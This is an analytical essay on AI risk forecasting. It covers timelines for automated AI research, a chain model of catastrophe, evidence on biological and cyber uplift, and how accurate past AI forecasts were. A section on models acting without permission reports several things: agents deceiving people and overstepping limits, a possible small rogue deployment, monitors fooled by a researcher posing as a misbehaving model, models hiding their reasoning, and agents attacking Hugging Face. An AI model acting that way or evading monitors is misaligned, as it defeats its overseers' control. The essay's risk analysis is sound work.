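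Greenblatt's formula shows how that could happen. Algorithms have to improve 2.5 times faster for overall progress to double. AI could achieve this with 5.3-fold uplift alone, or with 2.5-fold uplift and 2.5 times the usual computing power for experiments. In the second case, the uplift alone would have raised the rate of progress by only 44%. A company can't keep multiplying its chips the way it can keep improving its software, so the loop would run more slowly than Cotra's reading suggests. The need for chips would also give governments something to regulate.

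Progress can also speed up for reasons unrelated to automated research. Epoch AI found in April that three of four capability measures had accelerated, and traced this to reasoning models. METR thinks factors other than automated research probably also contributed to the first part of Anthropic's acceleration, in late 2025. METR attributes most of the present pace to AI, but Anthropic redacted METR's reasons.

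### Forecasts of full automation

Many timeline models start from METR's time horizon, so their dates depend heavily on how fast it doubles. For example, with a doubling time of two months and no other changes to its settings, the AI Futures Project's model gives a date of July 2027 for an AI that can automate all AI research. A doubling time of one month gives January 2027. Both dates are about a month later if the faster doubling began only in early 2026. METR's measured doubling time for models since 2024 is 89 days, so both dates depend on progress having sped up a lot.

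A calculation by hand shows the same sensitivity. GPT-6 Astra has a 50% time horizon of about 40 hours. Suppose full automation needs a horizon of one working year, 2,000 hours, or perhaps ten of them. That is 5.6 or 9.0 doublings, starting in mid-September 2026:

| Doubling time | Horizon of one working year | Horizon of ten working years |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month | March 2027 | June 2027 |
| 2 months | August 2027 | March 2028 |
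| 89 days | January 2028 | November 2028 |
| 7 months | December 2029 | December 2031 |

A tenfold error in the requirement shifts the forecast date by ten months at the measured rate, while an error in the doubling time can shift it by two or three years. If choosing research directions is a separate skill that improves slowly, every date in the table is too early.

Other forecasters start from different evidence. A METR researcher published a simpler version of the AI Futures Project's model, and METR (2026) included it in its February progress report. That was before Mythos Preview and before anyone had measured an acceleration at Anthropic. Benjamin Todd extended Anthropic's internal data on how much of its research is done by AI, in a post that Mowshowitz quotes. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel had put superintelligence at least most of a decade away, but changed his position in *The avalanche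 that hit math is coming for AI development* (November 2026). The researcher Ege Erdil gave two estimates in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, which Patel published the same month.

| Forecaster | Milestone | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Todd | AI research close to fully automated | Plausibly by the end of 2027 |
| Patel | AI matches the best human AI researchers | Within a couple of years |
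| Greenblatt, spring 2026 | AI matches people at AI research | Median of about 2031 |
| METR researcher's simpler model | 99% of AI research tasks automated | Median of about 2032 |
| Erdil | Full automation | Median of 2040 |
| Forecasting Research Institute's experts | AGI, at most five times the cost of a professional | About 20% by 2039 |

The forecasts differ partly because they use different milestones. The experts' definition covers nearly all desk work, so AI could take over AI research years before it meets that definition. An AI that does 99% of research tasks could also still leave people to do the slowest 1%.

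The later dates in the middle of the table are probably out of date. Greenblatt wrote in the spring that learning of a true fourfold uplift would cut the median estimate of the time until AI matches people at AI research from five years to about two and a half. Most of that change would come from concluding that models were closer to full automation than they had seemed, and little from the faster progress itself. METR's assessment implies an uplift of about that size if AI caused most of the doubling. If extra computing power caused half of it, the estimate would need a smaller revision.

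Patel's main reason is how quickly AI advanced in mathematics. The achievements are real and came much sooner than most people would have expected a few years ago. But because computers can check mathematical answers, this progress is better evidence about the parts of AI research that have a clear score, such as making training code faster, than about deciding what to try next.

Erdil gives about a 20% chance of an intelligence explosion before 2029 that yields AI better than any human expert, even though Erdil's median is much later. If this is roughly the same event as full automation, these forecasts imply a chance of about 10% a year for the next two years and only about 4% a year after that. This would make sense if today's methods will either achieve full automation soon or run into an obstacle that takes a long time to overcome.

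At two generations a year, Erdil's 20% estimate covers about four generations, or a little over 5% each. An intelligence explosion might not end in catastrophe, but if even one in fourteen did, this route alone would produce the 0.4% risk per generation that Dickens's argument could not establish.

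## What it takes for a dangerous capability to become a catastrophe

An intelligence explosion would still have to lead to something else before anybody died. The same is true of a model that can break into computer networks or solve problems in virology. For a capability to end in catastrophe, five things have to happen:

1. A model has the capability.
2. Somebody, or the model itself, tries to use it to do harm.
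3. Safeguards fail to stop the attempt.
4. The attempt works.
5. The harm grows to a catastrophic size.

The overall risk is the chance of the first link multiplied by the chance of each later one, given that all the earlier ones have happened. Here is an example with invented numbers for an imaginary model over one year.

| Link | Chance, given the earlier links | Overall risk if this link were certain |
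|---|---|---|
| The model has the capability | 50% | 0.03% |
| Somebody tries to use it | 20% | 0.075% |
| Safeguards fail | 30% | 0.05% |
| The attempt works | 10% | 0.15% |
| The harm becomes catastrophic | 5% | 0.3% |

Multiplying the five chances gives 0.015%, or about 1 in 6,700. The last link matters most, because making it certain would raise the risk twentyfold. Most testing before a release checks whether the model has the capability, and confirming that it does would only double the risk. Capability would have mattered far more earlier on, when a rise from 1% to 50% in the chance that a model has it would have raised the risk fiftyfold.

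A better model probably raises several of the chances in the table at once. More people may try to misuse it because they expect to succeed, its help is more useful to those who try, and it may be harder to monitor. Doubling all five chances raises the risk 32-fold, to 0.48%.

The table also covers only one attempt, while a popular model has millions of users. If the model has the capability, each attempt has a 0.15% chance of ending in catastrophe (0.3 × 0.1 × 0.05). With a hundred independent attempts, the chance of at least one catastrophe is about 14%. Real attempts aren't independent, since a safeguard that stops one person will often stop the next. But the number of people who try can still matter more than any other link.

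### Biology: how many people could, and how many would

*Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025) estimates a chain like this for epidemics that one person or a very small group causes on purpose. Its central estimate is that 89,000 people could make a suitable virus today without anyone stopping them. It estimates that very few of them would want to, and that about one attack in five would grow into an epidemic. Together, these estimates give a 0.15% risk of such an epidemic each year.

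Righetti then supposes that AI lets an extra tenth of science and engineering graduates make a virus as complex as influenza and helps them plan an attack. The number of capable people rises elevenfold, to 981,000, but the risk rises only sevenfold, to 1.05% a year. The newly capable people are mostly not biologists, and Righetti assumes they are less likely than specialists to try.

Part of that sevenfold rise comes from Righetti's guess that AI would double the share of non-biologists who try, because people may be more willing if they expect it to help them succeed. Without the doubling, the central values give a risk of about 0.65% a year. The 90% range for the risk with AI help runs from 0.15% to almost 13%, so its lower end is no higher than the central estimate without AI.

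Righetti's central estimate is that such an epidemic would kill 2.5 million people. That is far above LEAP's lower threshold of 50 deaths, but the higher threshold is more than 300 times the estimate.

### The virology threshold

The largest survey of expert opinion on this risk is from 2025. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 top generalist forecasters estimated the chance that people would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. They then said how various AI capabilities and safeguards would change their answer. These are the experts' medians:

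| Scenario | Risk per year |
|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.3% |
| AI matches a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test | 1.5% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make an influenza virus | 1.25% |
| The same, with strong safeguards | 0.4% |

The safeguards remove about nine-tenths of the increase in the scenario they apply to, but they are demanding. Companies would have to keep their best models' weights private and block jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to answer questions it should refuse. The law would also have to make sellers of synthetic genetic material check their customers and orders. The experts weren't asked to assume partial safeguards, so the 0.4% doesn't apply to a world where anyone can download a strong model.

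The troubleshooting test is the Virology Capabilities Test, which asks about problems that arise in laboratory work. Expert virologists averaged 22.1% on questions in their own specialities, according to *AIs are expert level at many virology skills*. OpenAI's o3 scored 43.8% and beat 94% of the experts on questions matched to their specialities. The Institute's median respondent had expected AI to match a top team only after 2030. The Institute checked with SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests models for biological risks, and found that o3 had already done so by April 2025.

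After o3 had passed the threshold, Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed a later panel of 77 superforecasters, biosecurity experts and virologists for *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*. The panel's median forecast for a large human-caused outbreak in 2028 was 0.3%, the same as the first panel's baseline and lower than the 1.5% a year that passing the threshold might seem to imply.

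The panels had different members, so the comparison is rough. One explanation is that the experts in the first survey were imagining a world where AI was advancing very fast in general. Someone who expects a capability after 2030 would take its arrival in 2026 as a sign of that, and would raise their risk estimate for that reason too. Another is that passing the test turned out to mean less than the experts had assumed. The generalist forecasters in the first survey had expected it to matter less. Their median risk estimate rose only from 0.38% to 0.7%, according to Forecasting AI Futures' *AI and Biological Risk*.

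### From the test to the laboratory

There is good evidence that test scores overstate how much models help beginners in a laboratory. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial from the summer of 2025 in which 153 people with little laboratory experience had eight weeks to complete tasks modelled on the steps of making a virus. All of them could use the internet, and about half could also use the best models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, with safety filters switched off. Four of the 77 people with models completed the three core tasks (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%).

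Parry and colleagues' forecasters had expected 27% for the group with models and 12% for the group without. For the group with models, virologists were furthest off, with a median forecast of 40%, and superforecasters were closest, at 16%. Experts therefore underestimated how well AI would do on the written test, but overestimated how much it would help people in the laboratory.

The trial doesn't rule out that models helped. People with models got further through most of the procedures, and a pooled analysis estimated a 1.4-fold advantage on a typical task, with a range from 0.7 to 2.6. So few people finished that the researchers could easily have missed a real effect. The trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling in the odds of completing the core tasks.

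In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), beginners with models were about four times as accurate on computer-based biology questions as beginners without them. They still did worse than the models alone, so they didn't get the full benefit of the models' ability. In the laboratory trial, both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, probably because watching someone handle cells teaches more than reading about it.

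The trial was easier than reality because the organisers supplied the laboratory and materials, but harder because a determined person could take longer than eight weeks. It is also weak evidence about trained biologists, who have fewer basic skills to learn and are better at spotting a wrong answer. As of mid-2026, nobody had published a laboratory trial with experts.

After seeing the results, Parry and colleagues' panel lowered its median estimate of the risk of an outbreak in 2028 from 0.3% to 0.2%. The panel also considered a hypothetical repeat of the study in which 25% of people with models succeeded, compared with 5% of those without. It put the risk in that case at 0.7%, only roughly double its original estimate, even though people with models were five times as likely to succeed in the laboratory. The forecasters evidently thought laboratory skill was only one of several obstacles.

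Models have improved a great deal since that trial. SecureBio tested GPT-5.6 Sol before its limited release in June 2026, and the model scored higher than any human expert on each of four tests of biological knowledge (*GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*, 2026). It improved most over GPT-5.5 on the test of facts that only a handful of specialists know, where it scored 68%, about nine points higher. SecureBio's biologists found that the model gave experts meaningful help but still needed a person's judgment.

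SecureBio also tested the model's safeguards after the release. The model refused 66% of high-risk questions, while the best models refuse more than 90%. Even a 90% refusal rate can overstate the protection, because a person who is refused can rephrase the question. OpenAI has since tried to deal with such users. It can make GPT-6 Astra refuse a wider range of questions from people it flags as potentially high risk.

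### Forecasting the next thresholds

In the second half of 2025, Forecasting AI Futures published median dates for when AI could give four kinds of help with biological weapons:

| Who gets the help | With known weapons | With new weapons |
|---|---|---|
| Experts | Already possible | Late 2026 |
| Beginners | Late 2025 | Early 2028 |

Nobody can clearly tell whether the late-2025 forecast was right. OpenAI treats its August 2026 version of GPT-5.6 Sol as having "High" biological capability, which roughly corresponds to giving beginners substantial help. But a company can do this as a precaution, without proof that the model has reached that level. The only large laboratory trial found no clear benefit, but it used older models.

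For new weapons, the forecaster relied partly on time horizons and expected models to complete eight-hour tasks reliably by around December 2026. GPT-6 Astra has a 50% horizon of one working week. If its 80% horizon is about a fifth of that, or eight hours, it probably could do this by September. But the forecaster called time horizons a very weak proxy for biological ability, and the laboratory trial is a good reason to agree.

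### Cyberattacks: many attempts, limited damage

Few people have both the skill and the wish to cause an epidemic, but people attempt cybercrime constantly, so there is a record of actual damage to compare with what models can do.

GPT-6 Astra can clearly find and exploit software flaws. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, an outside evaluation, describes a sharp increase in this ability over earlier models. For example, Astra found an unknown flaw in a widely used database system and turned it into a working attack. Irregular reported the flaw so that the developers could repair it.

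Reported cybercrime losses have grown much more slowly than AI capability. Losses reported to the FBI rose from $10.3 billion in 2022 to $20.877 billion in 2025, or about 27% a year. The rise in 2025 was 26%, according to Help Net Security's *Cybercrime losses break the $20 billion mark* (2026), so growth showed no sign of speeding up. Even the slower of METR's trends implies that AI time horizons grew about 35-fold over the same three years.

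About 85% of the 2025 losses came from fraud, where the criminal usually persuades the victim to hand over money. A model that excels at finding software flaws doesn't help much with that. For the first time, the FBI also counted complaints that mentioned AI. PPC Land reports that there were 22,364, with $893 million in losses. That is about 4% of all losses. SecureWorld's *FBI* (2026) calls the figure "a floor, not a ceiling", and it probably is, because victims often can't tell whether a scammer used AI.

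These figures also predate the models that caused most of the alarm. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April 2026, so the FBI's 2026 figures will be the first to cover a year in which models of that class existed. Even then, the total would be hard to interpret, because it depends on how many victims complain and can rise a lot without any single attack coming close to a catastrophe. The average complaint in 2025 was for about $21,000.

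The Binance theft shows how large a single attack can be. On 29 October 2026, hackers took about $6.3 billion from the exchange, most of it in about 20 minutes, according to AP's *Blockchain intelligence firms link North Korea to $6.3B hack on Binance* (2026). That equals 30% of all losses reported to the FBI in 2025, but it would take about 16 such thefts to reach LEAP's lower threshold of $100 billion. Binance and its partners froze roughly $3 billion, and the company promised to reimburse its customers in full.

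How much AI contributed to the Binance theft is disputed. According to Binance, the hackers used a fake job interview, a tampered developer tool and one of the company's internal AI tools (Constantin, 2026, *Binance says a fake job interview led to its $6.3B hack*). *Binance Traces $6.34 Billion Theft to Months-Long Intrusion Campaign* (EconoTimes, 2026) adds that these helped them reach the devices of engineers who worked on the company's wallets. The security executive Ori Segal argued in The Jerusalem Post that only the AI tool was new and that the other steps needed no AI.

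The attackers' history supports Segal. The FBI blames the theft on a North Korean group that it also holds responsible for stealing $1.5 billion from the exchange Bybit in February 2025 (Condon, 2026, *FBI blames North Korea for stolen billions from Binance in biggest hack*). The group already had the motive and much of the skill, so the theft is poor evidence of what a frontier model adds. But it suggests that a company can make itself easier to rob by giving an ordinary AI tool too much access, a danger that capability tests miss.

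### Models that act without permission

When the threat is the model itself, the model must be disposed to cause harm, either as a goal in itself or in pursuit of another goal. METR investigated this possibility at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI between 16 February and 16 March 2026. The companies gave METR access to their most capable internal models and to private information about how they used and monitored those models.

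METR defines a "rogue deployment" as a group of agents running on their own without people's knowledge or permission. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) concludes that internal agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start a small one, but couldn't have made it highly robust. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) specifies that the agents couldn't have hidden a large deployment from an active investigation, or kept one going if the company had made shutting it down a high priority.

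In early 2026, the first three links in the chain were plausibly in place for a small incident. The remaining barrier was the difficulty of keeping the deployment going and expanding it. METR expected this barrier to weaken substantially within months.

Agents given hard tasks often deceived people or overstepped their limits to finish the task or appear to have finished it. METR knew of no case outside artificial scenarios in which an agent had done anything egregious to gain long-term power. The motive matters because an agent seeking power has a reason to keep breaking rules after its task ends, whereas one trying only to finish the task may stop.

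The evidence on safeguards was mixed too. A METR researcher spent several weeks inside Anthropic acting as a misbehaving model, and disabled or fooled the company's monitors with modest effort. But monitors that could read the researcher's notes would have caught the attempt almost immediately, and a model has to do much of its planning in writing. This is less reassuring if the insiders who spoke to Axios in November are right that the most advanced models sometimes hide their reasoning.

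METR's conclusion also assumes that the company is investigating. A company has to notice a problem before it can investigate, and in July OpenAI took days to learn that its own agents had attacked Hugging Face. A deployment that couldn't survive a serious search might still do damage before the search began.

The report itself warrants caution. Companies could withdraw without anyone being told, and METR sometimes left out unflattering claims that it couldn't firmly defend and that mattered little to its conclusions. The models have also changed so much since March that the first result is weak evidence about today's models. METR tentatively planned to repeat the exercise in late 2026.

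### A strong defence or a lucky one

Evidence from the next few months will mostly concern the first three links. Testers can measure a capability within weeks and try to get past the safeguards, and companies can count how often people or models attempt something harmful. The trial with beginners took longer but tested part of the fourth link, whether an attempt works. The fifth link is the hardest to study because nobody can run an experiment on it. Righetti, for example, takes the number of deaths from the history of natural epidemics.

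Years without a catastrophe are weak evidence that a defence works if few people have tried to cause one. Suppose a strong defence fails to stop one serious attempt in 1,000 and a weak one fails to stop one in ten. The chance of no catastrophe after five attempts is 99.5% with the strong defence and 59% with the weak one, so a clean record is less than twice as likely with the strong defence. After 20 attempts, it would be about eight times as likely. If nobody has tried, a clean record provides no evidence about the defence.

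There may well have been no serious attempts to cause an engineered epidemic. Righetti puts the chance of an attack at about 1% a year without AI help, and the figures with AI help imply about 5%. The chance of five years passing without an attack would then be 95% without AI help and 76% with it. Even if AI had already made attacks five times as likely, we would probably not have seen one yet.

Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025), in *Dark Speculation*, call the habit of judging future risks only by past experience the "Lucretius problem". They propose that one team write detailed scenarios of AI disasters and that insurance underwriters, working separately, then estimate the probability and cost of each. American insurers already do something similar for terrorism, estimating their losses from an imagined attack on a particular street corner in Atlanta. The proposal would at least make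 people think about the fifth link, though the probabilities would still be guesses.

Failed attempts can provide better evidence than the absence of disasters, if somebody records how far they got. Suppose a company has four layers of defence that each stop 80% of the attempts that reach them. Of 625 attempts, about 125 would get past the first layer, 25 past the second, five past the third and one past all four. After the first hundred attempts, the company would probably have had no disaster, so if it recorded only disasters, it would think its defence was perfect. Records of the failed attempts would already show that about a fifth of those reaching each early layer got past it, and the company could use this to estimate the rates for the later layers.

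This estimate is valid only if the layers fail independently. A model that learned to hide its reasoning could get past several of them at once, and no one could foresee this from records of earlier models' attempts.

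## How accurate forecasters have been about AI progress

Nobody can yet score forecasts of an AI catastrophe by 2030. But many of the people who make them have also predicted test results, revenues and dates, and enough of those predictions have come due to show a pattern. General forecasters have mostly underestimated AI progress. AI 2027, the best-known fast scenario, predicted faster progress in 2025 than occurred, though progress in 2026 closed some of the gap.

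### The 2022 tournament

The most thorough test is the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran between June and October 2022, just before ChatGPT came out. Its 169 participants were superforecasters or experts in fields such as AI, climate, nuclear weapons and disease. The institute's *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* counts 80 superforecasters and 89 experts, though accounts of the split differ. Participants competed in teams, with prizes for accuracy and for arguments that persuaded others. By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had an answer.

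Four of those answers concerned how well AI would do on tests. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities that each group had assigned to what actually happened:

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
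| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The experts forecast AI progress more accurately than the superforecasters did, but the results on the other 34 questions complicate the case for trusting them about AI. On climate technology, both groups expected too much progress, and the experts were further off. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Specialists in both fields expected faster progress than the superforecasters did, so the AI experts' greater accuracy may be partly due to an optimism that specialists tend to share about their own field.

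Across all the questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, and both did far better than a sample of educated members of the public. But individual forecasters couldn't beat the two very simple rules of assuming no change and extending the current trend. The rules did well partly because many questions were about unlikely events, which didn't happen, or about quantities that change slowly.

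The median of everyone's forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual's forecast. There was weak evidence that these medians beat a forecast of no change, and no evidence that they beat extending the trend. This suggests that AI forecasts should start from a trend line and depart from it only for good reasons. But the trend can steepen, as METR found soon after its November 2025 projection.

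### Why four AI questions are thin evidence

If the four AI results were independent, multiplying the superforecasters' probabilities would give a chance of about 1 in 32,000 that all four would happen, and multiplying the experts' would give about 1 in 500. That would favour the experts by 65 to 1.

But the results weren't independent, because the same improvements in language models probably caused all of them. If all four depended only on whether models got much better at reasoning, then only the least expected result counts, and 8.6% against 2.3% favours the experts by less than 4 to 1. The true ratio is between this one and the one that assumes independence, and probably closer to this one.

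It is also unclear how much the experts knew about AI. Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* quotes Peter McCluskey, a participating superforecaster, who "didn't notice anyone with substantial expertise in machine learning". This is only an impression, since McCluskey met a small fraction of the participants. McCluskey also said that many of the superforecasters suspected recent progress in AI was the kind of hype that had led to earlier disappointments.

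The same scepticism may explain why superforecasters underestimated spending on training. The median superforecaster expected the most expensive training run by 2024 to cost $35 million. By mid-2023, a leak had already put the cost of training GPT-4 at $63 million.

More of the tournament's questions resolve in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%. A yes would therefore be stronger evidence for the experts than any single result so far, while a no would be very weak evidence for the superforecasters.

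### A benchmark contest that went wrong early

Forecasters had also underestimated AI progress before the tournament. In 2021 the AI researcher Jacob Steinhardt commissioned professional forecasters to predict scores on several benchmarks, including MATH. The best model at the time scored about 7% on MATH, and the forecasters expected 52% by 2025. Steinhardt was surprised that they expected so much progress.

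In the middle of 2022, a Google model scored 50.3% on the MATH benchmark, far in the tail of what forecasters had thought possible for that year. *Has Progress on Math been Surprising?* (Steinhardt, 2022) described progress as "much faster than predicted". The MMLU result was also in the tail, at about 68% against a forecast of 57%. Results on the other two benchmarks, both in computer vision, were within the range forecasters had considered plausible.

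Some of the apparent overconfidence came from the forecasting site, which limited how wide a range people could enter. One forecaster wrote at the time, "Why is the max SD so low???" and later said in a comment on *AI forecasting one year in* that a wider range might have covered the MMLU result but very probably not the MATH one.

Steinhardt's next predictions, for mid-2023, held up well. The MATH result fell at the 41st percentile of the forecast and the MMLU result at the 66th, both close to the middle. *AI forecasting two years in* (2023) concludes that the experts had done fairly well this time. Forecasters apparently needed only one bad surprise to correct their predictions for the following year, at least on tests whose recent scores were public.

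### Forecasts for 2025

A larger group tried the same thing with a year's notice. AI Digest, a website that explains AI progress, recruited 421 people, mostly through social media and its newsletter, to predict how 2025 would end. They were an unusual crowd. Half expected machines that could do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030, and three-quarters gave more than a 10% chance that such machines would lead to something as bad as human extinction. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* has the results. The starting values here include OpenAI's o3, which the company announced while the survey was open:

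| Measure | Start | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (AI research tasks; 1 matches the human baseline) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (repairing real software) | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (hacking competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
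| Americans naming technology as the country's main problem | about 0.4% | 2% | 0.625% |

The benchmark forecasts were well calibrated. Across the five tests, forecasters' 80% ranges contained the result about 81% of the time on average. The median FrontierMath forecast was nearly perfect, but this was partly luck. Forecasts made before o3 came out were about 30% too low, those made afterwards were about 10% too high, and the two errors largely cancelled out.

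Forecasters underestimated AI ability most on hacking. Some seem to have ignored the trend on Cybench, and others expected companies to avoid publishing high scores that would attract scrutiny. This error matters more than one about computer use would, because forecasters consider cyberattacks among the most likely routes to a catastrophe.

People who expected AI to transform the world within a few years still underestimated how much customers would pay for it. They started from an outdated revenue figure, but that explains only part of the error. The true revenue rate at the end of 2024 was about $6.4 billion, and tripling it gives $19.2 billion, still below the actual result. Only 58% of the forecasters' 80% ranges for revenue contained the result. The same forecasters overestimated public concern about technology more than threefold.

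They also gave only a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its rating of biological and related risks from medium to high, which it did. This is weaker evidence than a test score because the rating depends on a company's judgment about its own models, but it is consistent with the virology result, which came years before biosecurity experts expected it.

### Forecasts for 2026

The 2026 predictions run until 31 December, but several already look too low. In a survey that opened in April 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel for the longest 80% time horizon any model would reach by the end of the year. Experts said 3.4 hours, superforecasters 3.5 and the public 3, up from 1.5 hours when the survey opened. GPT-6 Astra's 50% horizon of about a working week implies an 80% horizon of roughly eight hours, more than double every group's forecast.

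The median expert on that panel expected an AI to manage eight-hour tasks at 80% reliability by 2030, and the median superforecaster expected it by 2028. Both forecasts, made months earlier, may have been wrong by years, although METR's newer tasks make the comparison inexact. In 2022 the superforecasters had expected slower progress than the experts, but this time they expected faster progress.

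Cotra did somewhat better with a set of everyday milestones. In January 2026 Cotra named five tasks that AI had about an 80% chance of managing by the end of the year and five harder ones at about 20%. Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) scores them as of 13 August:

| Field | 80% task | 20% task |
|---|---|---|
| Games | Play Pokémon as well as a ten-year-old: done | Match a strong new player at Slay the Spire 2: not yet |
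| Logistics | Organise a child's birthday party: unclear | Organise a wedding for 100: far off |
| Video | Make a coherent four-minute film: close | Make a festival-standard short: not yet |
| Game design | Make a passable visual novel: probably done | Make an excellent text game: not yet |
| Mathematics | Solve the hardest 2026 Olympiad problem: done | Write a paper for a top journal: arguably done |

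A calibrated forecaster would expect about four successes in the first column and one in the second by the end of December. By mid-August there had been three in the first and perhaps one in the second, which is slightly early. Cotra thought milestones were arriving 30–50% faster than predicted, and also noted that tasks chosen for being easy to specify tend to be easier for AI. The wedding task illustrates this, because it requires months of dealing with other people and nobody can score it automatically.

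Cotra's range for the 50% time horizon was less accurate. METR measured Astra's time horizon at a working week, which is at about the 80th percentile of Cotra's forecast for the end of December, even though Astra was released by September.

AI models seem to handle software tasks about twenty times as long as METR's figures suggest when the results are easy to check, according to Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026). Its author had expected them to handle tasks only about four times as long. The author had also expected AI to progress a bit more slowly in 2026 than in 2025, but now expected the opposite.

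Other annual predictions are harder to learn from because their results are reported as a count of hits. State of AI Report (2026), a yearly review of the field, has graded 69 of its own predictions since 2018 and found 33 right, 13 partly right and 23 wrong. In *Six or seven predictions for AI 2026*, Marcus, a long-standing critic of language models, counts 16 of his 17 confident predictions about 2025 as correct. He predicted, for example, that AI agents would remain unreliable. Saying that something hard won't happen within a year is usually safe, so 16 out of 17 doesn't show more skill than 33 out of 69. To compare the forecasters, we would need each one's probabilities for the same list of questions.

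AI systems have themselves become good forecasters. *A Dynamic Benchmark of AI Forecasting Capabilities* (2024) found that the best language models that year only roughly matched the median of people with little or no forecasting experience. On Metaculus questions from May to August 2026, ten professionals led the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question, a statistical tie, according to Ben Wilson's *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*. These questions resolve within months, so the bots have no more of a track record on rare disasters than people do.

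### Grading AI 2027

In April 2025 the AI Futures Project published *AI 2027*, a month-by-month scenario in which AI takes over coding in early 2027 and reaches superintelligence within the year. The scenario is more useful as a long list of dated claims than as a prophecy, which is how many people read it.

AI 2027's lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, and a co-author, Eli Lifland, graded the scenario's claims for 2025 in February 2026. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026), they estimated how fast each measure had moved compared with the scenario, where 100% means on schedule and 50% means half as fast. They put the overall pace at about 65%.

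The scenario's clearest overestimate was in coding. In the scenario, the top score on SWE-bench Verified rose from 72% to 85% by the middle of 2025, but the best model reached 74.5%, about a fifth of the predicted gain. The best score was still below 81% at the end of the year. The revenue forecast was slightly too low, with OpenAI at an annual rate of about $20 billion against a predicted $18 billion.

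How accurate the time-horizon forecast was depends on which prediction you grade. A graph the forecasters had shared put the 80% horizon at around four hours by the end of 2025, but the longest METR had measured by April 2026 was 1.5 hours. Progress was 66% as fast as the graph predicted. However, the graph contained an error, and progress was 104% as fast as in a central run of the model behind the scenario. Readers in 2025 had only the graph to go by, so it seems fair to count the forecast as an overshoot while giving the underlying model some credit.

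The 65% also depends on how the predictions are averaged. Taking the median of all 15 numerical predictions gives 84%, but seven of those were about computing power, which the authors thought was too much weight for one topic.

Outside checks have mostly been more favorable. *Checking in on AI-2027* (2025) found that reality was only about a month behind the scenario that autumn. In April 2026, *AI 2027 tracker* (2026) rated 27 of 53 claims as confirmed, ahead or on track and four as behind, with the rest still emerging or untestable. But it also said that most capability predictions were running late, which is hard to reconcile with those ratings. It found that some dangers came early. The scenario's AI becomes a formidable hacker in early 2027, and by the tracker's estimate, Mythos Preview reached that point about a year ahead of schedule.

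Political claims are easier to grade generously. In the scenario, the government helps to sideline people sympathetic to AI safety in 2027. FutureSearch's *AI 2027 Update* (2026) compares this to an event in February 2026, when the US defence secretary labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company refused some of the Pentagon's terms. The two events are broadly similar, but nobody who read the scenario in 2025 would have predicted the second from it.

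### The postponement and what 2026 did to it

Kokotajlo and Lifland, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, pushed back their forecasts during 2025. By January 2026 Kokotajlo's median forecast for full automation of coding was late 2029, and Lifland's early 2032. Marcus, in *The AI 2027 doomsday scenario has officially been postponed*, took such a delay as proof that national policy rested on a fantasy, and wrote that even Kokotajlo now doubted AGI would arrive this decade.

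Marcus was right that the scenario was running late and that such a detailed story was very unlikely to come true as written. But moving a median by a year or two does not withdraw a forecast, and Lifland's median was already 2030 when the scenario came out. By April 2026 Kokotajlo and Lifland had moved most of the way back, to mid-2028 and mid-2030 respectively. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) attributes the change mainly to time horizons doubling faster than they had assumed and coding agents becoming far more useful. FutureSearch, whose forecasters had been more sceptical from the start, moved only from 2032 to 2031.

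In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) graded the scenario again in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* and estimated that events were moving at 70–90% of its pace. Part of the improvement on the previous grade may come from leaving out the old benchmark predictions for mid-2025, which include the missed SWE-bench prediction. They concede that China has not brought its AI companies together, which the scenario had predicted by mid-2026, and that the survey they used to track public concern about AI showed no increase.

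Of two predictions for the end of 2026, one looks too high and the other may already have roughly come true. In a central model run at the scenario's speed, 80% time horizons reached about three working weeks, or 120 hours. Astra's 80% horizon was probably about eight hours, so even another doubling since then would leave it far short. The scenario also had AI making algorithmic progress 1.9 times as fast by the end of the year. METR's October assessment of Anthropic, which came after the August grading, suggests that this has roughly happened, if AI caused most of the company's acceleration.

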